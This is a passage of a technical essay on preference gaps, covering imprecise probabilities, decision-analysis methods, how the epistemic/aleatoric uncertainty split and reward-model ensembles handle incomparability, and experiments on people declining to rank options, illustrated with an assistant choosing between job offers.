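The philosopher Isaac Levi drew the same distinction for probabilities much earlier, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985). He calls a probability imprecise when a person has an exact one that nobody has managed to measure, and indeterminate when she has no exact one. To describe imprecision, he borrows a metaphor from the statistician I. J. Good, in which the exact probability is inside a black box and the set contains rival hypotheses about its value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, it is unclear whether Good believed in the exact probability or only found it useful for calculating.

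Levi insists that indeterminacy need not come from a lack of self-knowledge. A person may see clearly that her evidence doesn't justify an exact number, so even someone with perfect introspection and calculation could have an indeterminate probability. He also allows that she may not know which set of probabilities she has. Levi extends the distinction to utilities, so it also applies to the weight a person gives to pay.

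He argues that the two ideas permit different choices, and illustrates this with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You first choose between betting $100 on red and betting $100 on black. You then choose between betting $100 on "red or yellow" and betting $100 on "black or yellow". Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second.

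If b is the probability of black, red is a better bet than black when b is below 1/3. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − b, and "black or yellow" with probability 2/3, so "red or yellow" is also the better bet when b is below 1/3. Someone with a single value of b can therefore make the popular pair of choices only if b is exactly 1/3, which makes both choices ties. If she instead treats every value from 0 to 2/3 as permissible, each of her choices is best under some permissible value, and Levi does not require her to use the same value for both.

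Levi also records a reply from believers in exact probabilities, who can say that a rational person is committed to having an exact probability even if she has not yet lived up to that commitment. In the job offers example, the interval would then contain the weights that the principal could still adopt, with no fact yet about which one is hers. This position fits neither reading well, because it agrees with the ontic reading that she has no exact weight now and with the epistemic reading that only one weight can be right for her in the end.

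### Buying prices and selling prices

Walley stated the ontic reading only in terms of what people are prepared to do. De Cooman and Zaffalon explain it with prices in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the rumour about offer A is true. In the standard theory, the principal has one fair price for the ticket and would buy it for less or sell it for more. Walley allows two prices. With a credal set from 0.3 to 0.7, she would buy the ticket for anything below £30 and sell it for anything above £70. Between those prices, she need not be willing to do either.

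Bayesian sensitivity analysts use the same sets but assume what De Cooman and Zaffalon call "ideal precision". On this view there is a fair price, perhaps £52, but nobody has had enough time or asked the right questions to find it.

Both groups can use the same calculations because every rational system of buying prices corresponds to exactly one closed and convex set of distributions ("convex" means that the set contains all mixtures of its members). For example, the results of *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) hold whether one reads the numbers as bounds on an unknown expectation or as prices.

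### Unranked pairs in decision analysis

Decision analysts have separate methods for the two readings. Robust methods start from all the models that might describe the client, discard those that conflict with her answers, and report a preference only if it holds in every remaining model. Cailloux and Destercke give an example with three criteria, in which a client prefers an option with scores (0, 0, 2) to one with scores (0, 4, 0). If a score that two options share never affects how they compare, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). The pair (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2) is still unranked for lack of information, and further answers could in principle settle it.

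Outranking methods can leave a pair unranked even when the analyst has all the information the method requires. In a simplified version of ELECTRE III, one such method, an option counts as at least as good as another if it does well enough on enough criteria and has no deficit large enough to act as a veto. Suppose that, for the job offers, "enough" means half the criteria, and a deficit of five points or more is a veto. Each offer is ahead on one of the two criteria, but A is six points behind on free time and B is six points behind on pay. Both vetoes apply, so neither offer counts as at least as good as the other.

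A pay score of 11 would close the gap produced by the weights for a principal with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, but no salary would remove the veto on A, because A would still be six points behind on free time. The veto also depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. If it required a deficit of seven points, neither offer would be vetoed, each would count as at least as good as the other, and the result would be indifference. Outranking methods can therefore represent a gap in the client's own preferences, but they show that she has one only if the thresholds are really hers.

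Other researchers record the two kinds of unranked pair differently. Maria Silvia Pini, Francesca Rossi, Kristen Brent Venable and Toby Walsh did this for group decisions in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation* (2011). For each pair, a person may prefer one option, hold them equal or report them as incomparable, and a separate mark shows that her answer is missing. A missing answer may later be replaced by any of the others, including "incomparable". The system need not ask again about a pair marked "incomparable", because the person has already answered. This method separates missing answers from incomparability, provided that the people who report incomparability aren't merely unsure.

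In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) instead try to infer the difference from the structure of a person's statements. CP-nets are diagrams of preferences that hold when everything else is equal. Their example is a town that forbids dogs and permits cats but has no rule about bobcats. They call two outcomes strongly incomparable if the stated preferences do not link them even indirectly, as when nobody has mentioned one of their features. Outcomes are weakly incomparable if other preferences link them but don't rank one above the other, typically because people have stated preferences about each feature but not about combinations.

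The distinction helps a system decide what to ask next, but both kinds of incomparability may come from missing information. Someone may have told her assistant that she likes high pay and free time without mentioning her firm view about how to trade them off. Calegari and colleagues themselves suggest removing weak incomparability by adding another dependency between features.

### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from tastes

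In the example with weights, the principal's values left the offers unranked, but her beliefs can also do this. Suppose her weight on pay is exactly 0.4, and that A's free time scores 2 if the rumour about long hours is true and 6 if it is false. A loses to B by 1.2 points if the rumour is true and wins by 1.2 points if it is false. If q is the probability that the rumour is true, the expected difference between A and B is 1.2 − 2.4q. As q goes from 0.3 to 0.7, this falls from 0.48 to −0.48, so the offers are unranked even though her values are exact.

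Truman Bewley's theory of choice under uncertainty, first circulated in 1986, attributes all incompleteness to beliefs by combining a single utility function with a credal set. The theory of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok attributes it to tastes, since the probabilities are known. In *Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2012), Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella found a weakened version of the completeness axiom under which incompleteness can come from beliefs or from tastes, but not both. Later theories allow both sources and compare options on every permissible pair of a probability distribution and a utility function.

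Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measuring gaps in belief and gaps in taste separately. To measure gaps in belief, they compare a bet on an uncertain event with lotteries that have the same prizes and known odds. A principal might prefer a bet on the rumour to any lottery with a chance of winning below 30 per cent, prefer any lottery with a chance above 70 per cent to the bet, and have no preference in between. Her beliefs would then be incomplete by 0.4. To measure gaps in taste, they compare a lottery with known odds to guaranteed sums of money. If she prefers an even chance of £100 to any sum below £35, prefers any sum above £45 to the lottery, and has no preference in between, her attitude to risk is incomplete by £10.

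Karni and Vierø also define indifference in a way that fits the small improvement test. Two options are indifferent only if exactly the same options are preferable to each. If the principal prefers A+ to A but not to B, then A and B fail this condition and count as non-comparable.

Facts about the jobs can remove a gap that comes from beliefs, so an assistant should find out whether the gap comes from the principal's beliefs or her values. But a firm preference that appears after she learns the facts does not show that her values were exact. Suppose she has a credal set for the rumour and also weights from 0.4 to 0.6. If she learns that the rumour is true, the offers remain unranked. If she learns that it is false, A beats B by between 1.2 and 2.8 points at every weight, so she prefers A even though her weights still range from 0.4 to 0.6.

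Both readings are possible whether a gap comes from beliefs or from tastes. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 may describe her attitude to the rumour, or it may contain one exact degree of belief that nobody, including her, has identified. The same holds for the range of weights. The behavioural tests bear on whether people's answers in experiments can be used to separate beliefs from tastes.

### Choosing when the set leaves options unranked

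The assistant still has to accept an offer tonight, and the unanimity rule alone does not determine which options are acceptable. An option is maximal if no other available option beats it on every member of the set. An option is E-admissible if it is the best available option, or tied for best, on at least one member of the set.

When A and B are the only offers, both pass both tests. The tests give different results once we add offer C, which scores 4.8 on both pay and free time, and therefore 4.8 overall at every weight. C beats A when the weight on pay is below about 0.47, and beats B when it is above about 0.53. Neither A nor B beats C across the whole interval, so C is maximal. But at every weight either A or B scores at least 5, so C is never the best of the three and is not E-admissible.

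Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, uses a similar example to argue for E-admissibility. He objects that maximality compares options only in pairs. If C scored 5.2 instead of 4.8, every pair would still be unranked, but C would be the best option for weights near one half. Maximality treats the two versions of C alike, and Levi thinks a rational chooser should distinguish them.

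Walley, who defends maximality, points out that the two tests agree if the chooser can also pick any random mixture of the options. A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 at every weight. This beats C's 4.8, so C is no longer maximal once the coin toss is available. Levi replies that such mixtures are rarely among a person's real options. His reply is weaker here because an assistant can easily generate random numbers, but the principal may not want to choose her career by coin toss.

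On the epistemic reading, however, the principal has one exact weight, so C is certainly not the best offer for her. It may still appeal to a cautious assistant, because A or B could fall 1.2 points short of the best offer, while C can fall at most 0.8 short. An assistant that maximises the expected score would never choose C, whatever probabilities it gives to the weights, because the expected scores of A and B always add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5.

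Choices involving offer C can also help test the two readings. A principal who takes C over A in one choice and C over B in another cannot be using one exact weight, since it would have to be both below 0.47 and above 0.53. If her attitude is the whole interval, both choices are permissible. But this pattern doesn't show that she has a gap, because a complete ranking that rewards balance between pay and free time would also put C above both A and B.

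Some systems need a complete ranking, so they have to fill in the missing comparisons. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, propose choosing the complete ranking whose implied choices differ least from those implied by the original preferences, summed over every possible menu of options. Suppose the principal prefers A+ to A, and B is unranked against both. By their measure, the closest complete ranking ties A+ and B at the top, with A below them. It matches her choices on every menu except the one that contains only A and B, where it ranks B strictly above A. She doesn't have that preference on the ontic reading and may not have it on the epistemic one.

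### Where the mathematics stops

De Cooman (1999), in *Lower Desirability Functions*, proves a theorem that explains why the two readings are so hard to separate. A modeller learns which gambles a person accepts, and wants to know which others he is sure to accept. She will reach the same conclusions whether she assumes that he has one exact probability distribution or allows him a whole set. De Cooman calls this "Precision–Imprecision Equivalence".

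In the job-offer example, suppose the principal prefers B to a version of A with a pay score of 6, but prefers a version of A with a pay score of 11 to B. Whether she has one exact weight or a set of weights, every weight she has lies between 0.4 and 0.6. On both readings, the assistant can therefore predict her preference in any pair that every weight in this interval ranks the same way. *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic View* (Schollmeyer, 2019) describes a similar case in statistics, where both readings give exactly the same results in an analysis of interval data.

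The two readings lead to different conclusions when she turns something down. Suppose she says she does not prefer A to B at the original pay score of 8. If she has one exact weight and knows it, that weight is at most 0.5, so B is at least as good as A for her. If she has a set of weights, her answer shows only that at least one of them is 0.5 or lower, and she may not prefer B either. De Cooman's model records a minimum for how likely a person is to accept a gamble. It cannot record a refusal, although he notes that one could extend it with upper limits on that likelihood.

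An assistant could learn most about whether a gap exists from refusals, but they are ambiguous because a principal who doesn't know her own weight would also refuse. The same interval from 0.4 to 0.6 could come from a principal who answered two questions and then ran out of time, or from one who considered twenty salaries between 6 and 11 and said "neither" to each. An assistant that keeps only the interval and deletes the record of answers cannot tell these two principals apart.

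## Where a preference gap falls between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine learning researchers commonly divide a system's uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. A preference gap can fall into either part, depending on how the designers store it. If the assistant's uncertainty about the two job offers comes from missing knowledge, the principal may have a preference that it has not yet learned, but she may also have a gap.

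### Chance and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance in the outcome itself, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge and would shrink if the system learned more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would settle the word's meaning.

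A single probability cannot distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. One system may assign all its probability to a coin being fair, while another has no information about the coin and treats every possible bias as equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that averaging over the possible biases hides the second system's ignorance. To represent that ignorance, the system must store a probability for each possible bias as well as the average. These probabilities form a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities.

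The usual way to measure the two parts relies on entropy, which is highest when an outcome is hardest to predict. If the principal picks A with probability p and B otherwise, the entropy of her pick is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is one bit when p is one half, and zero when p is 0 or 1. Stefan Depeweg and colleagues set out the standard decomposition in 2018:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

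Total uncertainty is the entropy of the system's average prediction. The expected entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is how much the principal's choice would reveal on average about which model is right.

Suppose a system has two equally probable models of the principal. One predicts that she will pick A with a probability of 0.9, and the other with a probability of 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. In practice the models are usually an ensemble of networks trained separately for the same task. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), researchers routinely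 use this decomposition to choose which data to collect, to decide when a system should decline to predict, and to detect inputs unlike those it trained on.

### Four situations with the same forecast

Each system in the table predicts a 50 per cent chance that the principal will pick A if she has to name one offer, so each prediction has one bit of total entropy.

| Situation | What the system stores | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
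|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference: she firmly prefers one offer, and the system does not know which | "Always A" and "always B", equally probable | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Indifference: the offers are equally good for her, and she picks at random | One model, "A half the time" | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Known gap, one model: she has a gap, and she picks at random | One model, "A half the time" | 1 bit | 0 bits |
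| Known gap, two models: she has the same gap | One reward model for each of two permissible weightings, with equal shares | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A reward model scores options by how much people like them. In the bottom row, weights of 0.45 and 0.55 on pay are both known to fit the principal's values. A model with one weight ranks B first, and a model with the other ranks A first. Each gives its top option probability 1, so the expected entropy is zero. The decomposition treats the models' equal shares as equal probabilities of being the correct model, so it gives one bit of epistemic uncertainty, although there is nothing left to learn about the principal.

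The last two rows get opposite labels even though they describe the same principal and the same knowledge. A known gap gets the same label as indifference if the system stores it as one model, but the same label as a hidden preference if the system stores it as two.

Measuring uncertainty by variance does not change the result. The version in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds the average of p(1 − p) to the variance of p across the models. In all four situations the total is 0.25, and all of it falls on the same side as before. Replacing the two models with a credal set that contains every probability from 0 to 1 does not help either. One measure that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe for credal sets takes the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest as the epistemic part. Here that is one bit minus zero, so the gap again counts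 as ignorance, because the measure assumes the epistemic reading of the set.

The result also depends on how much randomness the models allow. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the two offers differ by only 0.6 points, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the models predict A with probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. The same gap is then 0.94 bits aleatoric and 0.06 bits epistemic. If the designers multiply every score by ten, neither model changes its ranking, but both predict less random picks, and more than 0.97 bits become epistemic.

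The decomposition behaves this way because it measures uncertainty about the principal's pick, whereas a gap is a fact about her values. Suppose she has a gap but always picks A before lunch and B after. A system that records the time of day can learn to predict every pick, so no aleatoric uncertainty remains, but she still has the gap. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note more generally that adding a feature can resolve uncertainty that looked aleatoric, and conclude that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are relative to a particular model and dataset.

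### Why high entropy does not identify a hard choice

Wang reaches a similar conclusion about policy entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the actions it could take. He argues that entropy cannot identify incomparability, because uncertainty and equality can also spread the probability evenly. He makes the same objection to perplexity, a related measure of how well a language model predicts the next piece of text.

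The four situations support this claim, since they all have the same total entropy. Splitting that total into epistemic and aleatoric parts answers part of the objection, because it separates a hidden preference from indifference. But a preference gap still looks like one or the other, so the objection holds for gaps.

Low entropy does not rule out a gap either. A principal who has no preference between the jobs may still follow a habit when she must choose, such as taking the higher salary. If the habit makes her 99 per cent likely to pick A, the entropy of her choice is only 0.08 bits. The system can predict her choice but would be wrong to conclude that she prefers A.

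### An ensemble that must agree

As an alternative, Wang proposes an agent that contains several similar reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. Most ensembles combine their members by averaging or voting, but this agent would prefer an option only if every member ranked it first. It would be indifferent between two options if every member scored them equally, and it would classify the choice as hard if the members disagreed. The idea builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible orderings to jurors inside one person's head.

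The ensemble leaves A and B unranked when its two members put weights of 0.45 and 0.55 on pay. As with the permissible orderings, a slightly higher salary for A would not make the members agree, so the ensemble gives the same answers that indicate incomparability in the small improvement test.

The ensemble has more trouble with indifference. Members with different weights can agree that two jobs score equally only if the jobs match on both pay and free time, so they can never agree that A and B are equally good. But a principal who gives pay and free time exactly equal weight is indifferent between A and B, and to represent her, every member would need a weight of 0.5. Whether the agent finds indifference or a gap therefore depends on how far apart its members' weights are. Wang offers the proposal as a conceptual exploration and leaves open how an agent would learn this spread.

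Wang also distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that remain good across a continuous range of possible weights and assumes that one of those weights is correct. The ensemble instead uses separate, exact weights and assumes that no single weight is correct. For the job offers, using a range or separate weights makes no difference, because the difference between two jobs' scores changes linearly with the weight. If the same job scores higher for the members at 0.45 and 0.55, it also scores higher at every weight between them. The only remaining difference is between the epistemic and ontic readings.

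### Disagreement as a sign of too little data

An engineer unaware of Wang's proposal would probably take the ensemble's disagreement as a sign of ignorance. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, ensembles are the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models for training language models. Researchers typically train several models from different random starting points and take variation in their scores to mean that the system has seen too few human comparisons. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses this variation to estimate epistemic uncertainty in active learning, where a system selects the examples that people should label next. An assistant that applied this method to Wang's ensemble would keep asking the principal about A and B, because her answers could never make the members agree.

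*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures two sources of uncertainty separately. It attributes disagreement within an ensemble to poor data coverage, and it classes variation in people's ratings of the same action as aleatoric. If a principal with a preference gap rated A higher on Monday and B higher on Tuesday, this method would treat her as a noisy rater and class her gap as aleatoric.

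Whether a preference gap counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on where the designers assume that chance enters. As *RewardUQ* explains, the Bradley–Terry model gives each option one fixed score and adds randomness only when a person compares two options, so all uncertainty about the scores is epistemic. Other researchers assume that the scores themselves vary at random. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), for example, trains a model that outputs an average and a spread for each reward. As the spread grows, the predicted chance of picking either option approaches one half, whatever the averages are. Given the same answers from the principal, designers could therefore represent a gap either as a wide spread, which is aleatoric, or as disagreement between models, which is epistemic.

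Some ways of summarising an ensemble also lose information required for the small improvement test. *RewardUQ* gives each option its own interval of plausible scores and counts a comparison as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. With weights from 0.45 to 0.55, offer A scores between 4.7 and 5.3. Raising its pay score from 8 to 8.2 changes that range to between 4.79 and 5.41. If these ranges are used as the intervals, they overlap, so the comparison doesn't count as confident, even though the improved offer is better at every weight.

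### Whether more data would separate the cases

One could collect more data and see whether the disagreement shrinks. If it persists, the principal may have a preference gap. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that weakens this inference. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the outcome in one setting but has no effect in a second, and all the training data come from the second. However much of this data the system collects, it remains one bit uncertain about the outcome in the first setting, and the standard measure classes all of that uncertainty as epistemic. A single observation from the first setting removes it.

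An assistant would be in a similar position if it had records of thousands of the principal's restaurant orders but knew nothing about how she chooses jobs. More orders would not reduce its uncertainty about the job offers, while one question about work might. Young concludes that whether uncertainty can shrink depends on what data a system can collect, and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only a different kind would remove.

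A known gap stored as two reward models fits neither description. No data would remove the disagreement between the models, because no fact about the principal makes one of them correct. This suggests that asking different kinds of question is a better test. In a noisy version of Young's example, where the outcome matches the hidden bit nine times in ten, the epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.53 bits. Ten observations from the right setting bring it below 0.01 bits on average. Disagreement that remained after ten well-chosen questions would be fairly good evidence of a gap, provided the designers knew they had found the right kind of question.

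Disagreement within an ensemble can also vanish for reasons unrelated to the principal. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy example. During training, their measured epistemic uncertainty fell from about 0.33 bits to about 0.0005, while the true value stayed at 0.53, because every network had learned the same cautious prediction. If engineers trained Wang's ensemble on a long record of forced choices between A and B, and the principal had picked each offer half the time, every member would likewise move towards a weight of 0.5, and the ensemble's output would indicate indifference. To keep the weights different, the engineers would have to fix them or learn them from other evidence.

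*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that small ensembles cannot produce every combination of the two kinds of uncertainty. If five models each make a definite prediction, they can only all agree, split four to one or split three to two, so the epistemic uncertainty must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20 per cent as the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, and rose with the number of networks in the ensemble. An assistant's estimate of how much it has left to learn about its principal could therefore change because its designers used a larger model.

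Other critics doubt that mutual information measures ignorance properly. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a result by Lisa Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information is not highest when a system knows nothing. If an assistant considers every probability of the principal picking A equally likely, the decomposition assigns it only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. If the assistant instead knows that she firmly prefers one of the offers, but not which, it knows more about her yet has a full bit of epistemic uncertainty. The same paper reports a finding by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that existing estimators perform little better than chance when outcomes are substantially random, as people's choices often are.

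A well-calibrated system would avoid some of these errors. According to *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), a system's spread of predictions must match the real spread among the cases it treats alike for the decomposition to reflect real randomness. Suppose the system treats 100 principals alike, and all of them face the same two offers. If 50 always pick A and 50 always pick B, a calibrated system has one bit of epistemic uncertainty about each. If all 100 pick at random, it has one bit of aleatoric uncertainty. But principals who pick at random could be indifferent or have preference gaps, and calibration does not show which.

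### Putting sets inside a distribution

Designers can avoid this confusion by representing the system's doubt separately from the principal's gap. A two-level model does this with a probability distribution over utility sets. Each set is a hypothesis about what the principal values, and the probabilities express the system's doubt about which is true.

Let u1 be a utility function that gives pay a weight of 0.55 and so ranks A first, and let u2 give pay a weight of 0.45 and rank B first. If the principal's set is {u1}, she prefers A, and if it is {u2}, she prefers B. If it is {u1, u2}, she has a gap, and we can assume that she picks at random when she has to choose. Two assistants might hold these beliefs about her:

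| | {u1} | {u2} | {u1, u2} | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that expects a hidden preference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 50% |
| Assistant that expects a gap | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 + 0.45 = 50% |

Both assistants make the same forecast, with one bit of total entropy. But one assigns a 10 per cent probability to a preference gap and the other assigns 90 per cent. Nobody can recover this difference from the forecasts alone.

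In this example, the aleatoric part equals the probability of a gap (0.1 bits for one assistant and 0.9 bits for the other) only because the model leaves out indifference. Suppose we add indifference with a probability of 0.3, and assign 0.3 to a gap and 0.2 to each firm preference. The aleatoric part is now 0.6 bits, twice the probability of a gap. Designers should therefore read that probability directly from the model instead of inferring it from entropy.

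In the three-hypothesis model, one forced choice also reveals little about whether the principal has a gap. If she picks A, the assistant that expected a hidden preference can rule out {u2} and raise the probability of {u1} to 0.90. The probability of a gap stays at 0.10, because the assistant gave A an even chance whether she had a gap or a preference it did not know.

Recent work on second-order prediction uses similar representations. *probly* (2026) defines a second-order predictor as one that outputs either a distribution over probability distributions or a credal set. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) uses credal sets to represent what a learner does not know. Neither form is a distribution over sets. Both represent uncertainty about which single distribution is correct, so neither can separately represent the possibility that a person's values support more than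 one ranking. The reward models in *RewardUQ* have the same limitation because they represent uncertainty about one true reward function.

### Updating on what the principal says

Now suppose the assistant that expected a hidden preference asks the principal to compare the offers, and she answers "I can't rank them". Assume that she would give this answer with a probability of 0.8 if she had a gap and 0.1 if she had a preference. The new probability of a gap is

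(0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47.

Her answer is eight times as likely under a gap as under either firm preference, so it multiplies the odds of a gap by eight. The chance of a gap rises from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent, and the chance of each firm preference falls to about 26 per cent. These results depend heavily on the starting probability.

| Probability of a gap before her answer | Probability after it |
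|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% |

Two designers can agree on what her answer means and still reach opposite conclusions about whether she probably has a gap, because they started from different probabilities. They could instead use every starting probability from 1 to 50 per cent, but the result after her answer would then range from 7 to 89 per cent. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss Lassiter's objection that very wide sets of starting probabilities can prevent learning altogether. If the designers allow every starting probability from 0 to 100 per cent, every value in that range is still possible after her answer, and after any number of similar answers.

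The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1 are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers could ask many people to compare pairs of options, then ask again after giving them more information and time. Among those who reached a firm ranking, the share who had first answered "I can't rank them" would be an estimate of the lower figure. The higher figure is harder to estimate, because some people who never reach a ranking may have a preference they still haven't found.

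Researchers could also offer "incomparable" as a separate answer from "equally good". Wang doubts that this would work at scale, because people would have to distinguish incomparability from uncertainty and indifference, which takes careful conceptual work. A small group of trained experts might manage it, but their answers would not represent everyone else's. Designers might instead derive the likelihoods from a theory of how people answer such questions, but then the probability of a gap would be only as reliable as the theory.

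The figure of 0.1 also assumes that a principal who has a preference usually knows what it is. Suppose that half of the 90 per cent probability of a preference belongs to cases in which she has not yet worked it out, and that in those cases she also answers "I can't rank them" with a probability of 0.8. The calculation becomes

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.485 ≈ 0.16.

The chance of a gap now rises only from 10 to about 16 per cent, while the chance that she has a preference she has not worked out rises from 45 to about 74 per cent. A two-level model therefore needs separate hypotheses for a preference she knows and one she has not worked out, or it will misclassify much of her own doubt as a gap.

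Repeating the question would not solve this. The principal would probably say "I can't rank them" again for the same reason as before, so her second answer would add little. If the two answers were independent, the second would raise the chance of a gap from 47 to about 88 per cent in the version without her own doubt.

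## Tests that try to reveal a preference gap in people

Repeating a question adds little, so experimental economists have looked for other behaviour that a preference gap would produce. They have let people decline to rank two options, improved one option slightly, charged a small fee to postpone the choice, and offered to settle it at random. Most wanted to know whether people have complete preferences, as standard theory assumes. An assistant also needs to know whether a person who has no ranking today would find one with more information or thought.

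Ordinary choice experiments rely on forced choice, in which the subject must name one option and the experimenter assumes that she prefers it.

### Letting people decline to rank

The most direct test adds an answer such as "I don't know" and counts how often people use it. Rewarding honest answers is difficult in such a test, because economists usually do so by giving subjects the option they chose, and a subject who answers "I don't know" has not chosen one. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes an early test, from 1985, in which the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know". About 10 per cent of subjects showed indecision. If the experimenter chooses at random, however, some people may give that answer because they like leaving the choice to chance.

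Nielsen and Rigotti told subjects that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their rankings, predict which of two new gambles they would prefer, and pay them according to that gamble. The algorithm ignored any comparison that a subject declined, but a guess could distort its prediction, so subjects who did not know their ranking had a reason to decline.

In one version, the algorithm estimated how strongly each subject disliked risk, then predicted her choice between a gamble paying $14 or $2 and another paying $9 or $5. A second version made no assumption about attitudes to risk. Whenever a subject ranked a gamble above a fixed reference gamble, the algorithm added a still better gamble, paying at least a dollar more in every case, to a pool from which she might later be paid. Subjects gave nearly the same answers under both versions.

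In the main sample, 639 people recruited online compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later would be a verb. For each pair, people could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. They also made a forced choice for each pair.

About 39 per cent of subjects declined at least once, and those who did declined about three times in 50 comparisons. Subjects seemed to distinguish declining from indifference. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent declined. Subjects also tended to decline when the two gambles' payoffs were far apart and to report indifference when they were closer.

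Nielsen and Rigotti then looked for the source of the missing rankings. About 47 per cent of subjects said they were unsure how likely a verb was. Of these, 43 per cent declined at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. When about 300 new subjects learned the exact odds, 37 per cent still declined at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that imprecise tastes, here attitudes to risk, matter more than imprecise beliefs. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not settle whether a subject has no exact attitude to risk or has one that she cannot identify.

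The wording of the answer makes this harder to settle, because someone who had a ranking but did not know it would also say "I don't know how I rank" the gambles. Of the subjects who declined, 75 per cent later explained that they had not known which gamble they preferred. Another treatment shows that missing information alone can produce this answer. Nielsen and Rigotti asked 200 new participants to compare a gamble paying $14 or a hidden amount x with one paying $14 or a hidden amount y, and 36 per cent declined. About half declined when tangled arithmetic obscured the payoffs. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people use the answer properly. But almost anyone would prefer the gamble with the larger hidden amount, so these participants lacked information about the payoffs rather than a preference.

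The much higher figure of 98 per cent comes from comparing each subject's rankings with her forced choices. When forced to choose, subjects picked the gamble they had ranked lower in 14 per cent of the pairs for which they had stated a strict preference. About 95 per cent of subjects reversed themselves at least once, and 98 per cent either did so or declined to rank a pair. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many reversals reveal preference gaps that subjects are unaware of. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between how often people reversed themselves on a pair and how often they declined to rank it.

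Ordinary mistakes could produce both results. A person with a complete ranking who slips once in 20 answers has a 90 per cent chance of reversing herself at least once in 45 comparisons. She will slip most often when two gambles seem about equally good to her, and other people may decline the same pairs because they cannot tell which is better. Subjects did make clear mistakes, failing in 11 per cent of cases to prefer a gamble that paid more whatever the word turned out to be. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that random variation in choice could explain the reversals, so the 98 per cent is weak evidence of how many people have gaps.

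The 39 per cent is a better measure of how many people will report that they cannot rank something, though it may depend on the instructions. When the experimenters showed everyone the technical details of the payment method, the share fell from 41 to 31 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (*Difficult Decisions*, 2025) also object that the method does not guarantee that honest answers pay best, and that a subject who prefers a random mixture of two gambles to either one cannot express this to the algorithm.

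### Improving one option slightly

The small-improvement argument in philosophy relies on a person's judgements about what is better. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that choices alone may distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. Their theory requires a record of every option a person would accept from a menu, not just the one she takes.

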